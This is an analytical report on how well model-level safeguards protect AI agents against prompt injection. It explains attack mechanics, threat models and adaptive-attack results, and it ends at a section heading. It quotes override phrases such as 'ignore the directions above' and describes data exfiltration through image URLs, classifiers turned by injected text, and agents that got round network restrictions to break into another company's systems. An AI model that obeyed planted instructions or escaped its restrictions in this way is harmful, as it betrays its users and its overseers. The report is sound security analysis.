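# Whether Imperfect Model-Level Safeguards Are Adequate Security for AI Agents

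## AI agents, prompt injection and the safeguards built into models

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. A language model by itself only produces text. Once a developer connects it to a mailbox or a bank account, some of that text triggers emails and payments, and an error that would only have produced a strange paragraph in a chatbot can lose someone money or expose their private information.

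Agents also read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and other people's code. Anyone who writes text that an agent reads can try to steer it. The companies that build agents respond partly by training their models to resist such attacks and partly by adding other models that look for them. Security specialists disagree about how valuable these protections are, since they stop many attacks but not all.

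### One request, step by step

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short description of an agent: a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is easiest to see in an example. Sander Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, imagines an email assistant whose user asks it to read the day's messages and forward any operational ones to the user's chief of staff. (Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking language models.)

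The developer first writes a system message that describes the job and lists the functions the model may call. The user's request follows it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes an email assistant with three functions, which read a message by its number, send a new message and forward a message to a recipient. The model can use the mailbox only through tool calls, which are lines of output that name a function and its arguments, such as read_email(0). Ordinary software around the model recognises the line, fetches the message and adds its contents to the end of the text so far. The model then runs again on the whole text, from the system message to the new email, and produces the next piece, which may be another read, a forward or a closing reply to the user.

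Suppose one of the day's messages includes a paragraph telling the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. The software fetches that message like any other and adds it to the model's input. If the model follows the paragraph, it outputs a forward call with the attacker's address in it, and the software executes the call. Schulhoff points out that the assistant may also forward the operational messages to the chief of staff, as the user asked, in which case the user sees a finished job and has no reason to look further. The attacker needs only the user's email address, and the user doesn't have to do anything careless.

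### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text planted in material that an agent reads, written to make the agent follow it instead of its user. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside published a small demonstration. Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the directions above it and give the translation as "Haha pwned!!", and the model did. Programmers were then building products on GPT-3 by adding a customer's text to the end of a fixed instruction, so a customer could override the instruction.

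Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program pastes a visitor's entry, such as a name, directly into a database command, the database will run any SQL the visitor has included in the entry. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

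In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. Inside the model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers do mark the parts of the text, and Wallace and colleagues describe special tokens that show where a system message, a user's message or a tool's output begins. But these markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give to the text that follows them. There is therefore some probability that a model will follow an instruction marked as tool output, whereas a database engine cannot run a parameter as a command.

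An agent often can't do its job if it disregards every instruction that its user did not write. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that an agent learns how to use a tool from documentation that somebody else wrote, and that an agent summarising one software issue may rightly go on to a second issue that the first one mentions. Similarly, if the email assistant reads a message sent at eleven o'clock saying that it replaces the rota sent at nine, it should take notice. They distinguish such instructions from attacks by where they came from and how far they change the task, both of which are hard to judge from the text.

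Attackers can deliver the text in many ways. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through retrieved material. It distinguished passive delivery, in which a search retrieves a web page containing the instructions, from active delivery, such as an email to the victim. The researchers found that text on a page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the human reader could not see it. A short first instruction could also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The US standards agency NIST calls attacks of this kind on agents "agent hijacking".

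The wording of prompt injections has changed since Goodside's demonstration. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about restructuring and never tells the model to ignore anything. Its action items include a claim that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI compares such attacks to social engineering, in which criminals trick human staff.

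### Planted text, forbidden requests and agents that overstep

In prompt injection, a third party attacks and the user is usually the victim. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the model's safety training should make it refuse, such as a draft of a phishing email. Writers define the terms differently. Schulhoff uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on a bare model and "prompt injection" for attacks on a model that a developer has set to a particular task, even if the attacker is the application's own user. Wallace and colleagues call a user's attack on such an application "direct" prompt injection. The narrower sense of prompt injection, in which the text comes from a third party, matters most for an agent that acts on its user's behalf.

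Schulhoff reports that his team found agents much easier to attack than chatbots. He suggests this is because a developer can tell a model never to discuss bombs, but has to tell an email assistant to send mail on some occasions and not on others. He gives no figures for this in the essay, so the size of the gap is unclear. If his explanation is right, a model's good record at refusing forbidden topics is weak evidence of how it will handle instructions planted in an email.

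An agent can also do harm without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on their network access and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were pursuing tasks in internal training and evaluation runs, and no outsider had directed them. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions would have had none to find, but a block on outgoing traffic can apply whatever the cause of the action. OpenAI had switched off some model-level safeguards for these runs, so the incident is poor evidence of how well those safeguards work when they are on.

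### Safeguards that depend on the model's judgement

A model-level safeguard is a protection that depends on a model's learned judgement. The easiest to add is a warning in the system message that emails are data and that the assistant must not obey instructions inside them. When Goodside tried a warning in 2022, telling GPT-3 that the text might contain tricks and that it must not listen to them, the model still answered "Haha pwned!!". Later versions also mark the outside text, for instance by wrapping it in tags, which David C says makes injection harder. Schulhoff considers warnings the worst defence of all, based on tests in early 2023. Those results are old, and a warning should have more effect on a model that has learned to prioritise the system message.

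*The Instruction Hierarchy* describes training of this sort. Wallace and colleagues ranked the system message above the user's message, and the user's message above anything a tool returns. For instructions that agreed, they took a request such as a twenty-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections into search results, and trained the first model to give its original answer anyway. They treated every instruction in a tool's output as one to ignore. This rule makes training simpler, but it also teaches the model to ignore legitimate instructions, such as the one in the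 eleven o'clock rota example.

OpenAI has since placed a developer's message between the system message and the user's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting policy exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions at level i allow, counting down from the system message. At each level,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they have none.

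Under this rule, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. In the inbox example, the user asked the assistant to forward operational messages to the chief of staff, and the planted paragraph asks it to forward the inbox to somebody else. If the user meant "to the chief of staff and nobody else", the model cannot follow both instructions and ignores the planted one. But the request, read literally, does not exclude a second recipient, so the model can follow both and the attack succeeds. Even a model that applied the ranking without error would therefore have to judge what its user had left unsaid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this kind of ambiguity one of its two main objections to relying on models alone.

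Models also learn the ranking through training, and no mechanism guarantees that they will follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to lower-priority text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily during training.

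Adversarial training tries to strengthen a model's habit of following higher-priority instructions by having it practise against an opponent. Guo and colleagues used a language model without safety training as the opponent. It receives the higher-priority instruction, such as to keep a PIN secret, and a fixed number of attempts. It writes a message, tries it on the current version of the defended model, learns whether the attack worked, and revises. Its final message becomes a training example, and a short program rewards the defended model if it keeps to the higher-priority instruction. The tasks are easy, so that failures come from the conflict between instructions rather than from difficult work. In some tasks the password is not secret, so a model that refuses whenever it sees a password loses reward. The trained model, a variant of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, also resisted kinds of attack that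 were not in its training, and its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

OpenAI does something similar for the agent in its Atlas browser. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that automated attackers look for injections that unfold over many steps, and that each new class of successful attack triggers retraining. The developer has to hope that the training generalises to attacks the search has not found.

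Another safeguard is a classifier, a second model that runs beside the main one and leaves it unchanged. Schulhoff describes the commercial products, which vendors call guardrails, as language models trained to label the main model's inputs and outputs as harmful or harmless. In the example, an input classifier would check each email before the assistant read it, and an output classifier would check the forward call before it ran. Because the classifier also reads the attacker's text, it can be attacked in the same way. Willison's 2022 post includes a demonstration by Marco Buono in which the planted text instructs the "injection detector" to report that no injection took place, and it does. That detector was an ordinary model with a prompt, and a purpose-trained one should do better against such a crude attack. But OpenAI says that classifiers on incoming text usually miss attacks as developed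 as the restructuring email, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. An output classifier can at least compare the recipient's address with the user's request.

### Controls outside the model

A system-level control is a protection that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a permission, a sandbox or a block on outgoing traffic. For the email assistant, it might be a rule in the mail software that allows forwarding only to the chief of staff's address. Even if the model follows the planted paragraph and outputs the call to forward a message elsewhere, the software does not send it. OpenAI compares this to a customer-service clerk whose computer caps the refunds he can grant. The company expects that someone will eventually deceive the clerk, and the cap limits the loss. Such a rule applies in the same way however persuasive the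 email is, but it would also block an honest forward to the chief of staff's deputy, because its author made no exception for that case. A model-level safeguard can take the circumstances into account, which also allows an attacker to manipulate it through the wording of an email.

Critics and defenders of model-level safeguards both expect prompt injection attacks to continue. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Schulhoff concludes that guardrails do not protect their buyers and probably make them overconfident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models help but holds that security must never rest on them alone. OpenAI defends its safety training as a layer that stops most of the attacks the company knows of, with limits outside the model to contain the rest.

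## What adequate security means: attackers, attempts and losses

Both sides expect some injections to succeed, so a list of failures is not enough to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. The judgment also depends on who is attacking and what the victim could lose. A safeguard that stops 99 of every 100 planted emails may be adequate for an assistant that strangers attack once a year, but not for one that a thief can email every ten minutes to try to empty a bank account. Security engineers write this down in a threat model, which states who may attack, through which channel, what they know, how many attempts they can make, and what they want.

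### The parts of a threat model

An attacker might want the email assistant to hand over the inbox or to send a forged instruction to the finance department. The goal determines what counts as a failure, so a test that looks only for stolen messages would miss the forgery. Attackers may also start with a smaller goal. Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, analysed 30 days of attacks from late 2025. According to @IT's *AIエージェントが「自律的に動くほど」侵入されやすい* (2026), the most common aim was to extract the system message, which helps an attacker work out an agent's tools and restrictions. Lakera's data combined traffic through its protection product with attacks in a simulation it runs, so the ranking may partly reflect what people try in a game.

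The channel is where the attacker can put text. Anyone can send an email, but usually only colleagues can edit a shared document. Web pages are more open than they look. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, contributors and outside adversaries among the people who can embed instructions in a page.

Knowledge means what the attacker has learned about the model, its system message and its safeguards. When a product is sold to the public, it is prudent to assume that attackers know a lot about it, because they can open an account and experiment.

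An attacker who has his own account with the same assistant can make more attempts and learn more from each failure. If he emails the victim and the attack fails, he learns only that the contents of the victim's inbox haven't arrived. On his own account, he can watch everything the assistant does, rewrite the email 200 times and send the victim only the version that worked. The victim's mail server then receives a single message, so a limit on suspicious emails per sender does little to limit his attempts unless the provider also detects the tests on his own account.

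Finally, the threat model needs to specify the loss if the attack succeeds, who bears it, and whether anyone can undo it. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but the loss is permanent when a stranger reads a private letter.

### A guarantee or an accepted loss

Even with the same threat model in front of them, two people can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, because they are applying different standards. One standard is a guarantee: no attacker in the threat model can reach the goal, whatever text he writes. The other is an accepted loss: the safeguard reduces the expected loss to a level that an identified party has agreed to bear. In its simplest form,

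expected loss = n × p × L,

where n is the number of attacks that reach the agent in a year, p is the average probability that an attack succeeds, and L is the average loss from a success.

Parameterised database queries meet the guarantee standard for SQL injection, but the guarantee covers only attacks within the threat model. It doesn't cover a thief who has the administrator's password. Similarly, the forwarding rule in the mail software gives a guarantee only if the software has no bug and the assistant has no other way to send. A trained model offers no such guarantee, even if nobody has yet found the text that defeats it.

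OpenAI's comparison with a customer-service clerk fits the accepted-loss standard, since an employer that caps refunds has decided in advance how much it can afford to lose. Shops treat shoplifting in much the same way, but the stock they lose is their own. The developer of an email assistant chooses the safeguard, but if it fails, the user loses the inbox and the people who wrote to the user lose their privacy without having agreed to the risk. If only the developer has accepted the risk, the standard is not met for the user or for those people.

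The dispute over model-level safeguards is partly about which standard applies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for something close to a guarantee, whereas OpenAI defends its training on the basis of how much loss remains. People applying these two standards could agree that, say, one attack in a hundred succeeds and still disagree about whether the safeguard is adequate.

Both standards have problems. Programmers can guarantee only what they can state as a rule, and no rule in a mail server captures "send only the replies that the user would have wanted". The accepted-loss standard is harder to apply here than in shops or flood insurance because attackers look for the wording and the task for which p is highest, and they attack more often when L is large. The average p from last year's tests can therefore be far too low for a real attack. This error matters little if the worst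 outcome is a spoiled summary, but it matters a great deal if the company could lose its payroll money.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 99% in five hundred. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, about a thousand, for a 63% chance. The extra attempts are a serious obstacle for someone who has to write each email by hand and wait a day for the result, but much less of one for someone with a program that generates and tests variants overnight.

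The formula holds only if p is the same for every attempt and every target. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better than it predicts. If some targets are much harder than others, attackers will do worse, sometimes much worse.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6 under repeated attack

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, reports measurements that can be used to check the formula. Anthropic used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its injections based on the model's responses. In the computer-use test, the model worked through a graphical interface. With extended thinking and Anthropic's additional safeguards on, 8.0% of single attempts succeeded. When the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal, at least one succeeded for 50.0% of the goals.

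If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 98% of the goals after 50 attempts and practically all of them after 200, but he reached only half. The table compares this result with others from the same card. Its last column shows the success rate expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the single-attempt rate.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts allowed | Goals or scenarios where at least one succeeded | Formula's prediction |
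|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use, with safeguards (extended thinking) | 8.0% | 200 | 50.0% | over 99.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use, without safeguards (extended thinking) | 12.0% | 200 | 42.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, coding, with safeguards (standard thinking) | 0.04% | 200 | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser, without safeguards (extended thinking) | 20.45% | 10 | 54.24% | 90% |
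| Sonnet 4.6, browser, without safeguards (extended thinking) | 0.24% | 10 | 1.29% | 2.4% |

In every row the attacker did worse than the formula predicts. The most likely explanation is that some goals are easy to reach and others are hard. If half the goals had a success rate of 16% per attempt and the other half had zero, the average would be the 8% that Anthropic measured. After 25 attempts the attacker would almost certainly have reached each of the easy goals, and the next 175 attempts would add almost nothing. The formula overestimates the attacker's success to some extent whenever targets differ, because a target's chance of surviving k attempts, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal targets is higher than its value at the average p.

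The other half are not necessarily safe, though. If 200 independent attempts at a goal all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Shade's attempts were also not independent, so a tool that tries different attacks might succeed where Shade failed.

The sample also appears to be small. Anthropic's 200-attempt figures for computer use are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 goals, although the card does not state the number. Such a small sample would explain the odd result that the attacker reached more goals with the safeguards on (seven of 14) than with them off (six of 14). Seven out of 14 is compatible with a true share anywhere between roughly 23% and 77%, so the result supports no estimate more precise than "about half".

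A company deciding whether to deploy the model therefore cannot assume that each of its own tasks has an 8% chance of failing under attack. Some may have almost no chance of failing, and others may be nearly certain to fail within a few dozen attempts. The company would have to test its tasks to find out which are which.

Sonnet 4.6's robustness also varies from test to test. In coding with extended thinking, Shade had no success in 200 attempts, with or without the safeguards. Anthropic responded by investing in stronger adversaries for future tests. In the browser test, with updated safeguards and standard thinking, the attacker succeeded in two of 389 scenarios (0.51%), but had only ten attempts at each. Anthropic has since reported that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, partly on the basis of a new benchmark. A later section covers research on more determined attackers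 against many other defences.

### One page, many agents

An attacker can target many agents at once by planting one set of instructions on a popular web page. If 100,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.1% chance of following the instructions, the attacker can expect to compromise 100 agents and gain access to 100 inboxes, even though the risk to any one user is low.

The expected number of compromised agents, 100, does not depend on the agents failing independently, but the spread around it does. Suppose that 999 planted pages in every thousand fail against all agents and the remaining one works against all of them. The average success rate is still 0.1%, and the average page still compromises 100 agents, but nothing goes wrong for a long time and then one page compromises all 100,000. Agents that run the same model with the same safeguards probably fall somewhere between this case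 and independent failure. An insurer could easily absorb the losses from independent failures but might not survive the loss of all the agents at once, although n × p × L is the same in both cases.

Attackers can reach many agents through web pages, and also through add-ons such as skills, which are written instructions that a user adds to an agent to teach it a task. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security company AIR built a harmless fake skill and got it past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, though this figure doesn't show how many agents a malicious skill would have harmed. Still, a malicious skill would probably succeed far more often than a malicious web page, because an agent is supposed to follow its skills.

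### Equal success rates, unequal stakes

Suppose two agents each encounter 1,000 planted instructions a year and follow 1% of them, so each is compromised ten times a year. One summarises web pages and can't send anything, while the other pays invoices of up to $5,000. If a bad summary costs its reader $20 in wasted time, the summariser's expected loss is $200 a year, which most owners would readily accept. The payment agent's expected loss is $50,000 a year if every successful attack takes the full $5,000. Reducing the attack success rate to 0.1% would still leave the payment agent losing $5,000 a year, 25 times as much as the summariser. Limiting payments to $50 would reduce the loss to $500 a year, even if the model still followed 1% of planted instructions.

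These figures are invented, and they understate the risk to the payment agent by assuming that both agents attract the same number of attacks. Google's threat researchers note that attackers generally weigh cost against benefit. The cost may already be low. Proofpoint, a security vendor, found criminals advertising tools for indirect prompt injection on underground forums, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives a starting price of about $150 a month. At a 1% chance of taking $5,000, each attempt on the payment agent is worth $50 to the criminal, so three attempts would on average cover a month's subscription. The summariser offers him hardly anything to steal. ThreatCluster's *Zscaler AI Manipulation Campaigns Exploit Indirect Prompt Injection Techniques* reports that the vendor Zscaler found a campaign in which attackers used a fake page of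 programming documentation to try to trick agents into sending them funds.

The owner of the summariser also has to check that it can't send data out, because an agent with no email tool can still leak it by displaying an image. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for handling customer records. The attacker put instructions in a public sales enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent looked up sensitive records and put them in the web address of an image. Loading an image sends its address to the server that hosts it, so whoever controls the server receives any data in the address. Salesforce restricted which domains its pages could contact, but the attacker's domain was still on the approved list.

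A paper by Noma Security, a vendor, describes the combination of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside as dangerous. Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers, programs that supply agents with tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Of the servers that could communicate externally, half also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data. A company can therefore create the dangerous combination by installing just one of these servers.

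### Attackers in 2026

The expected-loss formula depends on n, the number of attacks, but public data on n is patchy. Most of the data comes from companies that sell protection. It covers attempts and suspicious components, but not how many attacks succeeded or what the victims lost.

In April 2026 Google published a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures between two and three billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases such as variations on "ignore … instructions". They then used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content, because many of the pages were articles about prompt injection. People reviewed what was left. Most of the real injections were fairly mild. Some were jokes meant to change an assistant's tone, and others were meant to get a business recommended over its competitors.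 One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were attempts to steal data, less skilled than the attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. Other pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work.

Google also repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. Google has products to sell in this area too, but a finding that most attackers are amateurs does little to promote them. The larger weakness is that the search covered only Common Crawl, which leaves out private email, most social media and everything behind a login. The search also started from stock phrases, so it would probably have missed the polite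 restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced. The study is therefore weak evidence about attackers who target a particular company, though it is good evidence that crude injections dominate the open web.

Check Point, a security vendor, reports a much steeper rise. In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious payloads grew about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May, which implies roughly 0.2% in March. The company's summary page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), describes this as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections. But Check Point counted long payloads, which it considers more typical of attacks through documents and web pages, and users can also paste in long attacks. Its press release, *AI Has Crossed From Assistant to Operator* (2026), says only that the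 rise is "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine. Detection rates also depend on the detector and on whose traffic it screens, so other companies' agents will not necessarily encounter attacks in 1% of prompts.

Ox Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including ordinary software packages and tools and add-ons for agents, such as MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool's description). The share was 26% for flagged skills, none of which ran code on installation, the behaviour that a conventional malware scanner would look for. The magazine does not give the number of components flagged, so a buyer cannot use the 22% to estimate how likely a randomly chosen MCP server is to be malicious.

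Two audits of ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for the OpenClaw assistant, give both numbers, but the rates depend heavily on what is counted. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that the vendor Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. Snyk, also a vendor, scanned 3,984 skills and found critical security issues in 534, about 13%, but its reviewers confirmed malicious instructions to the agent in only 76, just under 2%. Of the 341 skills Koi counted, 335 contained instructions for users to install a fake prerequisite that stole passwords. The victims were people following a setup guide, so even an agent with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. At the time, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub.

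## How well model-level safeguards hold against attackers who adapt

A safeguard can block almost every injection on a fixed list and still fail almost completely against an adaptive attacker, who adjusts attacks to the particular defence they face. Many researchers have used the easier test, running a fixed list of known injections against the protected model and counting how many work. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 with a tool that rewrites its injections in response to the model's behaviour.

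### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Schulhoff and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to beat it. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

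Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers. Data Sentinel and MELON set a trap that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

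The researchers' main attack on agents was an automated search. A language model wrote variants of the planted text, and software inserted each variant into the material the defended agent read. A second model scored how close the agent came to doing what the attacker wanted. The higher-scoring variants went back to the first model for another round, up to 800 queries in all. Against other defences, the team trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning.

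They tested eight of the defences in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated tools such as a Slack workspace and a travel-booking service. They used 80 cases, each pairing an ordinary request with an attacker's goal. The table's search columns give the share of cases in which the search found at least one attack text that worked. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

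| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
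| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any new filter tested on that model with the fixed attack would have received a perfect score whether or not it worked. The search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. Training also protected much better against the fixed attack than against the search. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist injections, reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search's only from 100% to 96%.

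Some of the defences helped. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although the researchers expect that a larger search would succeed as often as before. PIGuard reduced the success rate against Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, probably because it blocked a lot of legitimate material. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 13 queries against undefended Gemini and 46 against Gemini with PIGuard, which is still a small number for an automated attacker.

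When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. An outsider can get the same score from an open-source filter by running a copy, but a commercial service need not reveal it. Lacking details of the defence hindered the search only modestly, at least against MELON. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about it and in 95% when it had the details.

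The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote injections by hand. Entrants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission, and together they beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search covered, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one entrant succeeded in each. The best individual among those who tried all 29 managed 75%. Some challenges were still hard, such as the one that combined GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, where only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions worked, depending on the model's reasoning setting.

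Model Armor was the only proprietary product among the twelve defences, and the researchers attacked it inside AgentDojo. They did not attack any company's shipped agent with all its protections switched on. The results discredit the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers, but they are weaker evidence of how well a current product would resist attack. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

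An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker had still more help here, with access to the models' internal weights, so a program could calculate which changes to the planted text would most increase the probability of the harmful tool call. On 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested on each model (all eight on Vicuna and six on Llama).

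The Llama agent had looked fairly safe before this, since it followed only 9% of the benchmark's ordinary injections with no defence. A trained detector that had flagged 61% of those injections flagged only 1% of the optimised ones aimed at Vicuna and 10% of those aimed at Llama. An attacker can't optimise injections this way against a closed model such as Claude, because he doesn't have its weights, so the result matters most for companies that build agents on models anyone can download. The researchers did not measure how much each defence interfered with legitimate work.

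### Learning from failed attempts

An adaptive attacker has two advantages over a fixed list of attacks, because he can keep trying and can learn from what goes wrong. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) separates the two. In its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another that has a job to do and something to protect, such as a password or an honest decision about a research paper. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw all of the defender's earlier answers. The defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones, as an assistant would if somebody kept opening new sessions.

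The attackers won none of their battles against Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in the first round, and 1.0% of those against Gemini. By the fifteenth round they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the totals were still rising. Part of this increase comes from the choice of scenarios, which the researchers revised during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

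A smaller experiment gives better evidence about how attackers learn from earlier attempts. Across three scenarios, attackers who could see their previous attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without that history won none of 36, although they had 15 attempts per battle, or 540 in total. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, so using it here would have missed nearly all of the danger.

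Failure rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a larger rerun of a scenario about keeping a password secret, Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. In one battle, Opus refused a direct request for the password but then included it in an explanation of how to encode a connection string. In a scenario where the attacker forged a reviewer's score for a research paper, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none. Opus had the best average score, so a company that chose its model on that basis would have picked the worst of the three for an agent that handles passwords.

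Jain and colleagues then tried a simple safeguard, adding a paragraph to the prompt that instructed the model to prefer the main task when later additions contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attackers' wins fell from 110 to 70 of 270 battles. They fell from 13 of 45 to none in the forged-score scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The paragraph addresses whom the model should believe, whereas in the password scenario the model seems to make a different mistake, revealing a secret while trying to be helpful.

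Giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds also cut the attackers' success, from 57.4% of battles to 31.5% in the three scenarios where the researchers tried it, presumably because a series of odd requests is more suspicious than any one of them. An attacker who rehearses on his own account can avoid this by starting a new session each time. To test whether rehearsed attacks would still work later, the researchers replayed 62 successful message sequences. These worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model, but in only 11.8% on a different model. An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing which model his victim uses, and attacks collected against one model are a poor test of another.

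No tools ran in these battles. A forbidden output counted as a failure even if ordinary software would have stopped the resulting action. The attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a skilled person might have won more often.

### Six thousand emails to one agent

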